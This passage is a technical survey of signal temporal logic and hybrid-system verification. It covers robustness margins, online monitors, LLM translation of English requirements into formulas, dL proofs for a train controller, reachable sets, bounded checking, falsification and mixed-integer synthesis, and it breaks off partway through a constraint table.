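The same event can have very different margins in space and time. Suppose a level-crossing barrier must be at 5 degrees or less when the train arrives, 30 s into the recording. If the barrier is flat at that moment, the margin in space is the full 5 degrees. But if it passed 5 degrees only 0.3 s earlier, that is the margin in time. A motor that started half a second late would leave the barrier above 5 degrees when the train arrived. The margin in time is often more useful for deadlines and hand-overs.

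### Monitoring before the recording is complete

All these calculations need the signal up to the end of the longest time interval, but a monitor that runs alongside the system has only the signal so far. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) therefore compute the range of robustness values, from worst to best, that could still result from the rest of the signal.

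The car's clearance can never be negative, so a future value of d − 20 is at least −20 and a future value of 30 − d is at most 30. The intervals narrow as the measurements come in:

| After the measurement at | Always d ≥ 20 | Eventually d ≤ 30 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s (42 m) | −20 to 22 | −12 to 30 | −20 to 22 |
| 4 s (29 m) | −20 to 9 | 1 to 30 | −20 to 9 |
| 5 s (21 m) | 1 | 9 | 1 |

After 4 s the interval for "eventually" lies entirely above zero, so the monitor can report that the car has met this requirement. For "always" it must wait until the end to report success, although it could report a violation as soon as one occurred. The last column combines the other two by taking the smaller of the lower ends and the smaller of the upper ends, which gives a safe interval but one that can be wider than necessary. After 3 s, no continuation of the signal can give the conjunction a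 robustness above 5, because a clearance that is good for one requirement is bad for the other, and the best compromise is 25 m.

For an "always" requirement, an interval of this kind falls below zero only when the violation happens, which is too late to brake. Earlier warnings require predictions from a model, so their reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

Yamaguchi and colleagues take a simpler route in RTAMT, an open-source library that turns STL formulas into monitors. The program waits until it has all the data and then gives an exact answer. It first computes the formula's horizon, the furthest moment in the future that can affect the result. The horizon of a predicate is zero, and each temporal operator adds the upper end of its interval. The program then rewrites the formula with operators that look back in time. Take a requirement that every request of strength 3 or more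 receives a grant of strength 3 or more within five seconds:

req ≥ 3 → F[0,5](gnt ≥ 3)

The rewritten version requires that any request made exactly five seconds ago has since been followed by a grant. It gives the same answer, but five seconds late. For Maler and Ničković's settling requirement, the delay would be 900 time units. Such a delay is acceptable in a test laboratory but rules the method out for an emergency brake.

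The library parses the formula once in Python, then runs the calculation for each sample in either Python or C++. It supports discrete time, with regular steps, and continuous time, with samples at arbitrary moments. It also connects to ROS, the usual middleware for robots, and to the simulation package MATLAB/Simulink. In the slowest configuration, continuous time in Python, an update took about 0.5 ms per sample, which at 100 samples a second would use 5 per cent of one processor core's time. C++ was roughly ten times faster than Python on an "always" formula whose interval ranged from 100 to a million steps. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this on a fast desktop computer, so a small on-board processor would take longer, but it should still be able to handle a few formulas.

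In one demonstration, researchers ran separate monitors on a simulated household robot for collisions, perception errors, the planned path and how well the robot followed that path. When they sabotaged the planner, the planned-path monitor reported a violation first, and the collision monitor reported one when the robot hit a desk. The order of the alarms identified the faulty component. However, the experiment favoured the method because the collision formula used the true positions of all objects, which are available in a simulator but not on a real robot.

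Robustness also helps testers look for failures because, unlike a plain verdict of "satisfied", it gives an optimiser a direction in which to search. For a model of an aircraft's elevator controls, Yamaguchi and colleagues used an optimiser to vary the pilot's commands and push the robustness down towards a violation.

### Where the margin misleads

A minimum compares numbers without regard to their units. Suppose the car must also keep its engine at or below 110 °C, and the engine reaches 109.5 °C. The combined robustness of the two requirements is then 0.5, set by the engine, because the spare clearance is 1 m. If distance is measured in kilometres, the spare clearance becomes 0.001, and distance is the critical requirement instead. Changing units can change the robustness value but not its sign. Designers can divide each predicate by a typical sensor error or by the range of the signal,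 but they then have to decide how many degrees are equivalent to a metre. Some variants of STL let them attach weights to parts of the formula.

Robustness here depends only on the worst moment. A car that touches 21 m once and otherwise stays 80 m back has the same robustness as one that drives 21 m behind the lorry for an hour. The 2016 and 2019 papers mentioned above both propose measures based on averages. A plain average would not work, because its sign no longer shows whether the car kept the rule. On the drive that ends at 18 m, the average of d − 20 is almost 35, even though the car broke the rule. Other researchers replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, mainly so that optimisers can work with it.

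Samples can miss a violation that happens between them, just as a train in a grid model can jump over a narrow strip of track. RTAMT's discrete-time monitors check only the samples, and its continuous-time monitors hold each value constant until the next sample, so neither would detect a dip in between. We can again address this by requiring a margin at the samples. If the clearance can change by at most 20 m/s, a margin of 1 m is just enough with a measurement every 0.1 s, but a measurement every second would require 10 m.

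An implication is true whenever its left side is false, which causes the same problem in STL as it did in GR(1). In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, the request signal never rises above 2, so no request occurs. The rule about granting requests still has a robustness of 1, although the recording doesn't show how the system responds to requests. In another example, the request reaches 4 and the grant only 1. The robustness is −1 because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is lowering the request by 1, even though the grant falls short by 2. RTAMT also supports an extension of STL in which the user marks signals as inputs or outputs. With the inputs fixed, the robustness is plus infinity in the first example and −2 in the second.

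The most serious limitation of STL for safety is that a formula applies to one trajectory at a time. The train at 61 m and 20 m/s, which can no longer stop in time, still meets the requirement x ≤ 100 with a margin of 39 m. Checking a formula against every trajectory that a model allows is a separate problem from monitoring and a much harder one.

### Writing the formula

All of this assumes that someone has written the right formula. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues say that writing it is difficult partly because engineers use many features to describe a signal's behaviour, and partly because specification languages vary widely in what they can express.

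Many designers start from a catalogue of patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) draws on such catalogues for LTL, where "visit" and "avoid" each have a fixed formula and the user fills in the places. For STL, the user must also supply thresholds and times. A settling requirement has the same structure for a voltage and a robot arm, so an expert can check it once and others can reuse it, but a requirement that fits none of the patterns still needs an expert.

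A program can choose thresholds from data. Given recordings of acceptable drives and the template G(d ≥ c), it can choose the largest c that every drive satisfies, which is the smallest clearance in the recordings. For the single drive above, c would be 21 m. Tumova and colleagues point to several methods that learn the thresholds or the whole formula, some of them from examples of both good and bad behaviour. A threshold found this way describes what the drivers did, so if they all followed too closely, the learned formula permits following too closely. A single additional recording can lower the limit further.

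Most recent work uses language models to translate English into STL. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs*, trained a small model to draft formulas and had GPT-4 revise each draft using five similar examples. The revised formulas matched the reference in 56 per cent of cases on their own dataset and 45 per cent on DeepSTL, an older dataset of English sentences generated from a grammar. Human judges, who accepted different wordings of the same formula, rated 62 and 55 per cent as correct.

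A year later, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model for the task. In *ReasonSTL*, they reported that it scored 81 per cent on DeepSTL, against 66 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.4. They also built a harder test, STL-Bench, in which most requirements involve arithmetic. For example, "10,000 ft" has to become 3,048 m, and "within half an hour" has to become [0,1800]. On the English half of STL-Bench, their model, now with tools for unit conversion, matched 51 per cent of the references, compared with 26 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for GPT-5.4.

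Much of that gap comes from the scoring. When people checked 100 English cases for meaning, Claude and the specialised model were both right 53 per cent of the time. On about 200 requirements people had written without templates, they scored 53 and 54 per cent, a difference that is noise in a sample of this size. More importantly, models from the first half of 2026 got the formula wrong almost half the time on realistic requirements.

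*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar error rates on another benchmark. GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, made errors in translating 42 to 55 per cent of instructions into STL, depending on their complexity. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained for the task made errors in only about 2 per cent. Part of its advantage probably comes from familiarity with the benchmark's conventions. These are not always consistent, as 114 of the instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas.

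Results for LTL are similar. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success falls as instructions get longer and formulas get larger and more deeply nested. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) notes that older tests, on which scores are near perfect, leave out the step of connecting each proposition to something in a new environment. For STL, this step includes choosing the right signal. Ye and colleagues list mixed-up signals among the typical errors of the large models, along with invented operators and wrong unit conversions.

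Errors in the temporal operators can be harder to see. One of Fang and colleagues' examples requires that whenever a signal z₂ leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5 during the first 500 time units, another signal z₁ must exceed 1 within 200 units and stay there for 50. The reference formula is

G[0,500](|z₂| > 0.5 → F[0,200] G[0,50](z₁ > 1)).

GPT-4 wrote the response as F[0,200](z₁ > 1) ∧ G[0,50](z₁ > 1), which puts the two operators side by side instead of nesting them and so requires z₁ to be above 1 from the start. A fine-tuned model nested them correctly but began the formula with F[0,500] instead of G[0,500]. Its formula requires the implication to hold at only one moment, and the implication holds whenever z₂ is within its range. Nearly every recording therefore satisfies the formula, including those in which z₁ never responds.

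Sometimes the English itself is ambiguous. In another of Fang and colleagues' examples, a robot that has come too close to an obstacle must stay at least 1.5 m away for 30 consecutive seconds "within the next 50 seconds". The reference formula uses F[0,50] G[0,30], which lets the 30 seconds end as late as 80 seconds after the encounter. The sentence could equally mean that all 30 seconds must fit into the 50, which would be F[0,20] G[0,30].

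Asking a model to translate an instruction several times and comparing the answers catches some errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 78 per cent of the translations that varied across five attempts were wrong, but so were 37.5 per cent of those that stayed the same. Their method also has a model translate each formula back into English and compares the result with the original instruction. It accepts a formula only if the combined score from both checks passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of all instructions results in a wrong formula being accepted. With that share at 10 per cent, the method accepted 35 per cent of the STL translations. Because the limit is a share of all instructions, including those whose translations were rejected, up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong. The guarantee also requires new instructions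 to resemble those used to set the threshold.

An easier check is to run the draft formula on a few recordings for which the engineer already knows the right verdict, including both good behaviour and violations. Every recording of a working system satisfies the formula that begins with F[0,500]. One recording in which z₂ leaves its range and z₁ stays at zero exposes the mistake, because that recording also satisfies the formula, although it should not.

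## Hybrid automata and differential dynamic logic: modelling and proving

A few recordings of a machine can reveal that a formula is badly written, but no number of recordings can prove that the machine always satisfies a formula. Proving this requires a model of every trajectory the machine could follow, including the moments when its behaviour switches. A hybrid automaton represents such a model as a diagram of modes. Differential dynamic logic (dL) represents it as a program and includes rules for proving theorems about that program.

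### Modes, guards and resets

Yu, Lee and Bae, in *STLmc*, build a hybrid automaton from these parts:

- a finite set of modes, such as "accelerating" and "braking", and a list of real-valued variables, such as position and speed;
- an initial condition, which fixes the modes and values in which a run can start;
- a flow for each mode, usually a set of differential equations that the variables follow in that mode;
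- a mode invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in the mode;
- jumps between modes, each with a guard, the condition under which the system may jump, and a reset, which determines the variables' values after the jump.

A guard permits a jump but does not force it. The system must jump only when staying in the current mode would break that mode's invariant. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, two thermostats control the heaters of neighbouring rooms. While both heaters are off, the first may switch on once its room has cooled to 17 degrees, and the mode invariant requires the room to stay above 10 degrees. The automaton therefore describes thermostats that react at once, thermostats that react at 12 degrees and all those in between, and a proof about the automaton covers them all.

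The train that must stop by position e needs two modes:

| | Accelerating | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | x′ = v, v′ = A, t′ = 1 | x′ = v, v′ = −B, t′ = 1 |
| Mode invariant | t ≤ T and v ≥ 0 | t ≤ T and v ≥ 0 |
| Guard for entering the mode | x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e | none |
| Reset on entering the mode | t becomes 0 | t becomes 0 |

The variable t is a timer for the control cycle. When it reaches T, the controller has to choose again, and it may choose the same mode. The guard for accelerating is true if the train could accelerate for a whole cycle and still stop by e. With the earlier figures (e = 100 m, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s², T = 1 s), the controller of a train at 20 m/s may choose to accelerate only if x ≤ 30.6 m.

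The condition v ≥ 0 keeps a braking train from reversing, but it also prevents time from passing in the braking mode once the train has stopped, because further braking would make the speed negative. A proof of x ≤ e still holds, since the train's position no longer changes. However, if the train is too close to e to accelerate again, the model has no run in which the train stands still for ten seconds. An engineer who wants to check deadlines should add a third mode, "stopped", with x′ = 0 and v′ = 0.

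The table also sets no minimum time between two choices. The controller could choose after half a second, again a quarter of a second later, again an eighth of a second after that, and so on, making infinitely many choices before one second had passed. Computer scientists call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion.

Here the infinitely many jumps in a finite time are an artefact that a minimum cycle time would remove, but they can also come from a reasonable physical model. Suppose a ball leaves the floor at 10 m/s, gravity is 10 m/s², and each bounce halves the speed. The flights last 2 s, 1 s, 0.5 s and so on, which adds up to 4 s. A real ball then lies still, but the model makes infinitely many jumps before 4 s and defines no state after that. A simulator that processes one bounce after another never gets past 4 s. The usual remedy is again to add a mode for the ball at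 rest.

### What an algorithm can decide

For a safety requirement, the basic question about an automaton is reachability, meaning whether any run leads to an unsafe state. An algorithm can always answer this question for timed automata, a restricted class that Alur and Dill introduced in the early 1990s. In these automata, every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, jumps can reset clocks to zero, and guards compare clocks with whole numbers.

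Two sets of clock readings then allow the same future jumps if they agree in their whole parts, in the order of their fractional parts and in which fractions are zero. Once a clock passes the largest number in any guard, its exact reading no longer matters. This leaves finitely many cases, so a program can search them all. Unlike the cells of the train's grid, these cases lose nothing that matters for reachability, so the search produces no spurious runs. However, the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

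*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya, 1995) extended the result to initialised rectangular automata. In these, each variable can change at any rate between two constants, such as 1 to 2 litres a second, and guards compare one variable at a time with constants. "Initialised" means that a jump must reset any variable whose range of rates it changes. The proof replaces each variable with two others, which track its lowest and highest possible values at constant rates, and then rescales them into clocks.

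Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability becomes undecidable when a timed automaton is given even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and keep its reading. Such an automaton can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

The hot-water tank introduced at the beginning is already outside the decidable class. Under the designers' assumptions, its level changes by 0 to 2 litres a second with the valve open and by −1 to 0 with the valve closed. Switching the valve changes this range but does not reset the level. The train is further outside, because its position changes at a rate that is itself a variable.

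It is still possible to prove a particular automaton safe, but each method below involves a trade-off. Some rely on a person for the difficult step, some give approximate answers, and some check only runs up to a certain length.

### The train as a program

Feng and colleagues prove their train controller safe in dL, which was designed for systems that combine discrete steps with differential equations. Its programs have seven constructs:

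| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := θ | gives x the value of the expression θ |
| x := * | gives x an arbitrary real value |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true and otherwise aborts the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follows the differential equation for any length of time during which Q holds |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α ; β | runs α and then β |
| α* | runs α any number of times, including zero |

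In front of a condition P, the box [α] means "after every run of α". The safety claim for the train is then

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

where

- Init is A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
- Ctrl is (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
- Plant is t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
- Safe is x ≤ e.

In words, if the train initially has enough room to stop by e, then it is at or before e after any number of control cycles. Ctrl allows either braking or accelerating, but the test aborts every run that accelerates without enough room, so the claim covers every driver who accelerates only when the test permits it.

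The box refers only to the states in which runs end, but a train should also be safe in between. The model therefore lets Plant stop after any length of time up to T, so that every moment of a journey is the end of some run. If the engineer instead added the test ?(t = T) to force each cycle to last exactly T, the formula would not cover the motion between two choices. It could then hold even if a train braked to a halt beyond e in the middle of a cycle. Time cannot pass in the model once the train has stopped, so t would never reach T, the test would fail and the run would not count.

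Aborted runs create another problem. A box formula is true if the program has no runs, so a test that can never succeed makes any such claim about the program provable. The same problem arises if the condition x ≤ e is attached to the differential equation. The model then has no run beyond e, so safety could be "proved" even for a train with no brakes. This is the dL version of the implication with a false left side, which caused trouble in both GR(1) and STL. An engineer can guard against it by also proving that the program has useful runs, using the diamond formula ⟨α⟩P, which means that some run of α ends in a state where P holds.

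### Proving that the train stops in time

The loop in the formula can run any number of times, so no one can prove the claim by working through the runs one at a time. Instead, the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every cycle. (It has a different role from a mode invariant, which restricts how long the system can stay in a mode.) For the train, the loop invariant is that the train can still stop:

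x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

together with the facts that A, B and T are positive. The proof has three obligations.

1. The loop invariant holds at the start. This is immediate, because Init contains it.
2. The loop invariant implies safety. Since v²/(2B) is never negative, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e gives x ≤ e.
3. One cycle preserves the loop invariant. If it holds before Ctrl and Plant run, it also holds afterwards, whichever choice the controller made and whenever the cycle ended.

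The last obligation splits into two cases. Suppose the controller brakes. The rate of change of x + v²/(2B) is then

v + 2v·(−B)/(2B) = v − v = 0

so the quantity keeps its value. What the train gains in position, it saves in stopping distance.

Now suppose the controller accelerates. After s seconds, the train has position x + vs + As²/2 and speed v + As, so the quantity in the loop invariant has become

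x + vs + As²/2 + (v + As)²/(2B).

This expression grows with s because v is at least zero and A and B are positive. The cycle lasts at most T seconds, so the expression is largest at s = T. Its value there is the left side of the guard, which must be at most e for the controller to accelerate. The loop invariant therefore holds at the end of the cycle and, by induction, after any number of cycles.

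The proof has no grid, so it gives the exact limit for each speed, whereas the finite model of the train rejected many states from which the train could still stop. The proof leaves A, B, T and e as symbols, so it holds for every train of this kind, every stopping point and journeys of any length. Feng and colleagues build on such proofs by extracting a run-time shield from the controller and allowing for unknown parameters in the train's response.

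The claim is only about safety, however. A train that never leaves the station satisfies it.

### What a person has to supply

KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for dL, checks proofs like this one and carries out many of the steps. The engineer supplies the model, the claim and usually the loop invariant. KeYmaera X then breaks the formula down one construct at a time. A choice becomes two claims, a test becomes an assumption, and a loop becomes the three obligations above. When only statements about real numbers remain, it passes them to an arithmetic solver.

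The arithmetic is decidable if it contains only polynomials, with quotients such as v²/(2B) rewritten as products. But in the worst case, the time needed to decide it grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The accelerating case for the train already has seven: x, v, s, A, B, T and e. For larger models, engineers often have to simplify the arithmetic by hand before the solver can finish.

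The accelerating case used the solution of the differential equations, which is a simple polynomial in time. Most differential equations have no such solution, and the arithmetic solver cannot handle solutions that contain exponentials and sines. The braking case avoided this problem by using only a rate of change, without calculating the train's future position. For a more complicated system, someone has to find a quantity whose rate of change has the right sign. KeYmaera X can search for some of these quantities automatically, but no program can find one in every case.

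The loop invariant is the hardest part to guess because it amounts to a formula for a set of states from which the system can stay safe. For the train, it follows from secondary-school physics. A proof attempt may fail because the system is unsafe, the invariant is too weak, or the solver ran out of time.

### Checking deadlines with reachable sets

The dL formula for the train contains no deadline, whereas STL requirements often include one, such as coming to rest within 30 seconds. One way to check such a requirement against every trajectory is to compute where the system can be at each moment. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues do this in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* with existing programs such as CORA and SpaceEx, which follow the whole set of initial states forward in time. For each sampling time and each interval between two sampling times, these programs produce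 a set that contains every state the system could be in. The sets are usually larger than necessary, because exact ones are generally impossible to compute for hybrid systems.

Roehm and colleagues rewrite the STL formula as a combination of conditions on these sets, such as whether the whole set at 3 s lies in the region x ≤ 100. The rewritten formula may be stricter than the original but is never weaker, so proving it proves that every trajectory satisfies the original. The sets also cover the intervals between samples, so the proof includes those times. Roehm and colleagues assume that the automaton has no Zeno behaviour.

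In their example, a vehicle crossing a junction must keep its speed at 10 or more until it has covered a distance of 10, within 2 units of time:

(v ≥ 10) U[0,2] (x ≥ 10)

Computing the sets took 3.8 seconds, and checking the formula took another 0.15. An engineer who has already computed the sets to rule out collisions can therefore check further requirements in little extra time. An older approach turns the requirement into an extra automaton and runs it alongside the system, but Roehm and colleagues report that the combined model typically becomes too large to analyse.

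The sets record where trajectories can be but not which point belongs to which trajectory. Suppose trains start at position 0 with constant speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, and each must be between 50 and 60 m at some moment in the first six seconds. Every train meets this requirement, since even the slowest reaches 50 m after 5 s. But the trains are spread from 30 to 60 m at 3 s and from 50 to 100 m at 5 s. They are never all between 50 and 60 m at once, so the check fails.

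The engineer can fix this by splitting the starting speeds into bands and following each band separately. For example, all trains with speeds from 10 to 12 m/s are between 50 and 60 m at 5 s. Four bands are enough to cover the whole range here. CORA already splits its sets to improve accuracy, which produces a tree of sets instead of a single sequence, and Roehm and colleagues' method can check every branch.

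A failed check thus leaves three possibilities: the system violates the formula, the sets are too loose, or the rewritten formula is too strict.

### Bounded checking with a margin

Yu and colleagues' tool, STLmc, searches for counterexamples with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of equations and inequalities. STLmc writes a logical formula that describes all trajectories of the automaton up to a certain length and adds the condition that the trajectory violates the requirement. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, no trajectory within the bounds violates the requirement.

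The user also sets a threshold ε for the robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. STLmc enforces this threshold by tightening every predicate in the formula by ε. With ε = 0.05, the requirement that the train stay at or before 100 m becomes x ≤ 99.95, and the requirement that it come to rest, v ≤ 0.1, becomes v ≤ 0.05. With ε = 1, the velocity requirement would become v ≤ −0.9, which the train could satisfy only by reversing. The same ε applies to metres and metres per second, so the choice of units matters here, as it did for robustness.

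Under a negation, or on the left of an implication, the tool loosens the predicate instead. One requirement for the thermostats is

G[2,4](x₀ − x₁ ≥ 4 → F[3,10](x₀ − x₁ ≤ −3))

where x₀ and x₁ are the two room temperatures. With ε = 2, the condition on the left becomes x₀ − x₁ ≥ 2, so it applies more often, and the one on the right becomes x₀ − x₁ ≤ −5, so it is harder to meet. STLmc found a counterexample to this stricter version in 14.7 seconds.

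Such a counterexample shows only that some trajectory has a robustness of at most 2, so that trajectory may still satisfy the original requirement, for example with a margin of 1. To find out, the engineer has to look at the trajectory's robustness, which STLmc can plot. Finding no counterexample is a stronger result, because every trajectory within the bounds then has a robustness of at least ε.

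This guarantee holds only up to a time limit and a maximum of N events, where an event is either a jump or a moment when some part of the formula changes between true and false. The time limit alone would not bound the number of events, because a signal that oscillates quickly can cross a threshold any number of times in one second without a jump. The search does not find violations that need more than N events.

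Yu and colleagues tested the tool on small models, including two batteries, two water tanks, two cars and a railway crossing, with three formulas for each version of a model:

| How the variables change | Event bound N | Formulas | No counterexample | Size of the encoding (logical connectives) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions of time | 20 | 15 | 7 | 800–18,800 | 2.7–559 s |
| Polynomials in time | 10 | 15 | 6 | 900–7,300 | 2.6–185 s |
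| General differential equations | 5 | 24 | 6 | 500–1,800 | 3.3–856 s |

The size of an encoding does not reliably predict how long the tool takes to check it. One encoding with 18,800 connectives took only 25 seconds because the water levels were linear functions of time. For the thermostats, which follow differential equations, an encoding with 1,200 connectives took almost 14 minutes. In that run, the tool first ignored the equations and listed 3,580 possible sequences of events. It then tested these sequences against the equations on 25 processor cores and ruled them all out.

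For linear and polynomial models, the solvers give exact answers. For general differential equations, STLmc uses dReal, which works to a chosen precision (0.001 in these tests). dReal is reliable when it reports no solution, but a solution it reports may exist only if the equations are changed by about that amount.

A plain "always" requirement is easier to check. On the same thermostats and with the same limit of five events, STLmc took 1.3 seconds to check one, and the reachable-set program SpaceEx took 0.24 seconds. The nested deadlines account for most of the difference between 1.3 seconds and 14 minutes. The results cover models with a handful of variables and runs of 5 to 40 seconds, so they do not show that the method could handle a complete vehicle.

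### Searching for a violation

Many systems have no usable equations. A controller may contain a neural network or a supplier's software that outsiders cannot inspect. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give this as one reason engineers turn from verification to falsification, a search for one trajectory that violates the formula. A falsifier needs only a simulator. It picks a starting state and a sequence of inputs, runs the simulation and computes the robustness of the result. An optimiser then proposes new values that should lower the robustness. The search ends when the robustness becomes negative or the simulation budget runs out.

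If the simulator is accurate, a trajectory with negative robustness shows that the system violates its specification, and anyone can replay the trajectory to confirm this. Failing to find such a trajectory does not prove that the system satisfies the specification.

The train shows how a search can miss a violation. Suppose a designer knows that a train at 20 m/s may accelerate up to 30.6 m, and programs the controller to accelerate whenever x ≤ 30 m and to brake otherwise. The falsifier varies the starting position between 0 and 50 m, with a starting speed of 20 m/s, and computes the robustness of G(x ≤ 100):

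| Starting position | What the controller does | Where the train stops | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | accelerates once | 89.4 m | 10.6 |
| 25 m | accelerates once | 94.4 m | 5.6 |
| 30 m | accelerates once | 99.4 m | 0.6 |
| 31 m | only brakes | 71 m | 29 |
| 9 m | accelerates twice | 110.6 m | −10.6 |

The margin shrinks as x grows from 20 m to 30 m, then jumps to about 30 just beyond that point. An optimiser that starts at 20 m and moves in small steps therefore stops at 30 m, with a lowest robustness of 0.6, and misses the violations between 0 and 9 m. Every train that starts in that range is still at or before 30 m after its first second of acceleration. Because the designer's rule ignores speed, the train then accelerates again, this time from 22 m/s, and overshoots.

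Random sampling would have worked better in this case. The dangerous positions make up 18 per cent of the range, so 20 random starts would find at least one violation with a probability of about 98 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also note that random sampling is often effective. It becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows and the dangerous region shrinks, so falsifiers use optimisers that combine local steps with wider exploration, including ant-colony methods, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Attempting a dL proof would have exposed the mistake without any search, because the third obligation fails for a train at 30 m and 22 m/s.

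Developers compare tools for hybrid systems in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition held with the ARCH workshop. The spacecraft-docking model in Yu and colleagues' tests also comes from the workshop. In the falsification category, tools search for violations of the same requirements on the same models. The results record how often each tool finds a violation within a fixed budget and how many simulations it needs. They are useful for choosing a falsifier, but a system may still violate a requirement even if no tool finds a violation.

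A successful search can produce hundreds of violations that all come from one fault. Zhang and colleagues sort them into classes so that engineers don't have to inspect each one. Their method divides the time intervals in the formula into segments and classifies violations by which parts of the formula fail in which segments. Some classes contain others, so the program can often rule out many classes with one test. For the train, the overshoots from 3 m and from 8 m have the same cause, so an engineer needs to see only one.

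### Joining deadlines and proofs

Reachable-set computation and bounded checking can handle deadlines, but only for fixed parameter values and over a bounded time span. A dL proof has neither restriction, but dL has no direct way to express deadlines. Two lines of work try to combine these advantages.

In *Exploiting Invariance Properties to Certify Always and Eventually Signal Temporal Logic Operators*, Han and Sanfelice first change how STL represents time. They label each state with a pair (t, j), where t is the clock time and j is the number of jumps so far. When the ball in the earlier example lands after 2 s, its velocity is −10 m/s just before the bounce and 5 m/s just after. An ordinary signal can have only one value at t = 2, but in hybrid time the velocity is −10 m/s at (2, 0) and 5 m/s at (2, 1). An STL formula can then refer to both a range of clock times and a range of jump counts.

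This definition also covers Zeno runs, but an "always" formula applies only to moments that the run contains. The bouncing ball's run never reaches 5 seconds, so it vacuously satisfies every requirement of the form "always between 5 and 6 seconds".

To prove a timed requirement, Han and Sanfelice add a timer and a jump counter to the system as extra variables. The deadline then becomes a condition on the state, and the formula no longer needs a time interval. They can certify the resulting formula with functions of the state, without computing reachable sets. A Lyapunov function, for example, decreases along every trajectory and can show that the system reaches a target within a certain time. For a train braking at 5 m/s², the speed is such a function, and it shows that a train travelling at 20 m/s stops within 4 s, wherever it is on the line. For most systems such functions are much harder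 to find, which Han and Sanfelice describe as the drawback of their approach.

*A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* (Ahmad and Jeannin, 2021) extends dL with timed operators. The formula [α] F[1,5] P means that in every run of α, P holds at some moment between 1 and 5 seconds. In the paper's example, a skidding car switches on its traction control, and its wheel rotation must fall below a limit within that interval.

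The main difficulty is a program made of two parts, α; β, because the deadline keeps running when α ends and β begins. Ahmad and Jeannin add a clock q that measures how long α takes, and their rule shifts the interval for β to [max(0, 1 − q), 5 − q]. If α takes 2 s without bringing the rotation down, β has to do so within its first 3 s. Applying such rules repeatedly can reduce a timed claim to ordinary dL formulas, which existing methods can then be used to prove. Ahmad and Jeannin prove that the rules are sound.

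The logic covers only part of STL. It has no timed "until", and one timed operator cannot stand directly inside another, which excludes the previous section's requirement that a signal settle by a deadline and then stay settled. Results for short runs can also mislead, because a formula with a deadline of 30 s places no condition on runs that end earlier. In the two-mode train model, time stops when a braking train comes to rest, so a train that only brakes from 20 m/s has no run longer than 4 s. The claim that this train passes the 1,000 m mark within 30 s would therefore count as true. With the extra "stopped" mode, the runs are long enough for the deadline to apply, and the claim is false.

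## Computing a controller from a signal temporal logic formula

Synthesis computes the machine's inputs from the formula and a model of the machine, whereas checking and falsification start from an existing controller. Most methods for STL treat synthesis as an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the inputs at each time step. The engineer can require a robustness of at least zero and optimise something else, such as energy use, or can maximise robustness. Maximising robustness gives a useful answer even when no input sequence satisfies the formula, because the best trajectory violates the formula as little as possible.

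### Truth values as numbers

Suppose the train is at 40 m and moving at 20 m/s. It must stay at or before 100 m for the next five seconds and come almost to rest within that time:

G[0,5](x ≤ 100) ∧ F[0,5](v ≤ 0.1)

Once a second, a planner picks an acceleration aₜ between −5 and 2 m/s². The speed must not fall below zero, and the train moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ + aₜ/2 and vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ.

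All of these conditions are linear, and computers can solve linear programs with many thousands of variables. The formula can't be expressed in a linear program, because "eventually" leaves open when the train has to be slow. Mixed-integer programming represents such choices with binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. Tumova and colleagues trace its use for STL to work by Raman and colleagues in 2014. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Smith and Leahy still call it the dominant approach.

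The encoding gives each predicate one binary variable per time step, here pₜ for x ≤ 100 and qₜ for v ≤ 0.1. A large constant M links them to the motion:

xₜ ≤ 100 + M(1 − pₜ)
vₜ ≤ 0.1 + M(1 − qₜ)

If pₜ is 1, the train must be at or before 100 m at time t. If pₜ is 0, the limit is so high that it excludes nothing. Further constraints copy the structure of the formula. They compute the truth value z of a formula from the truth values z₁, …, zₘ of its parts:

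| Formula | Constraints |
|---|---|
| "and", "always" | z ≤ zᵢ for every i, and z ≥ z₁ + … + zₘ − (m − 1) |
| "or", "eventually" | z ≥ zᵢ for every i, and z ≤ z₁ + … + zₘ |

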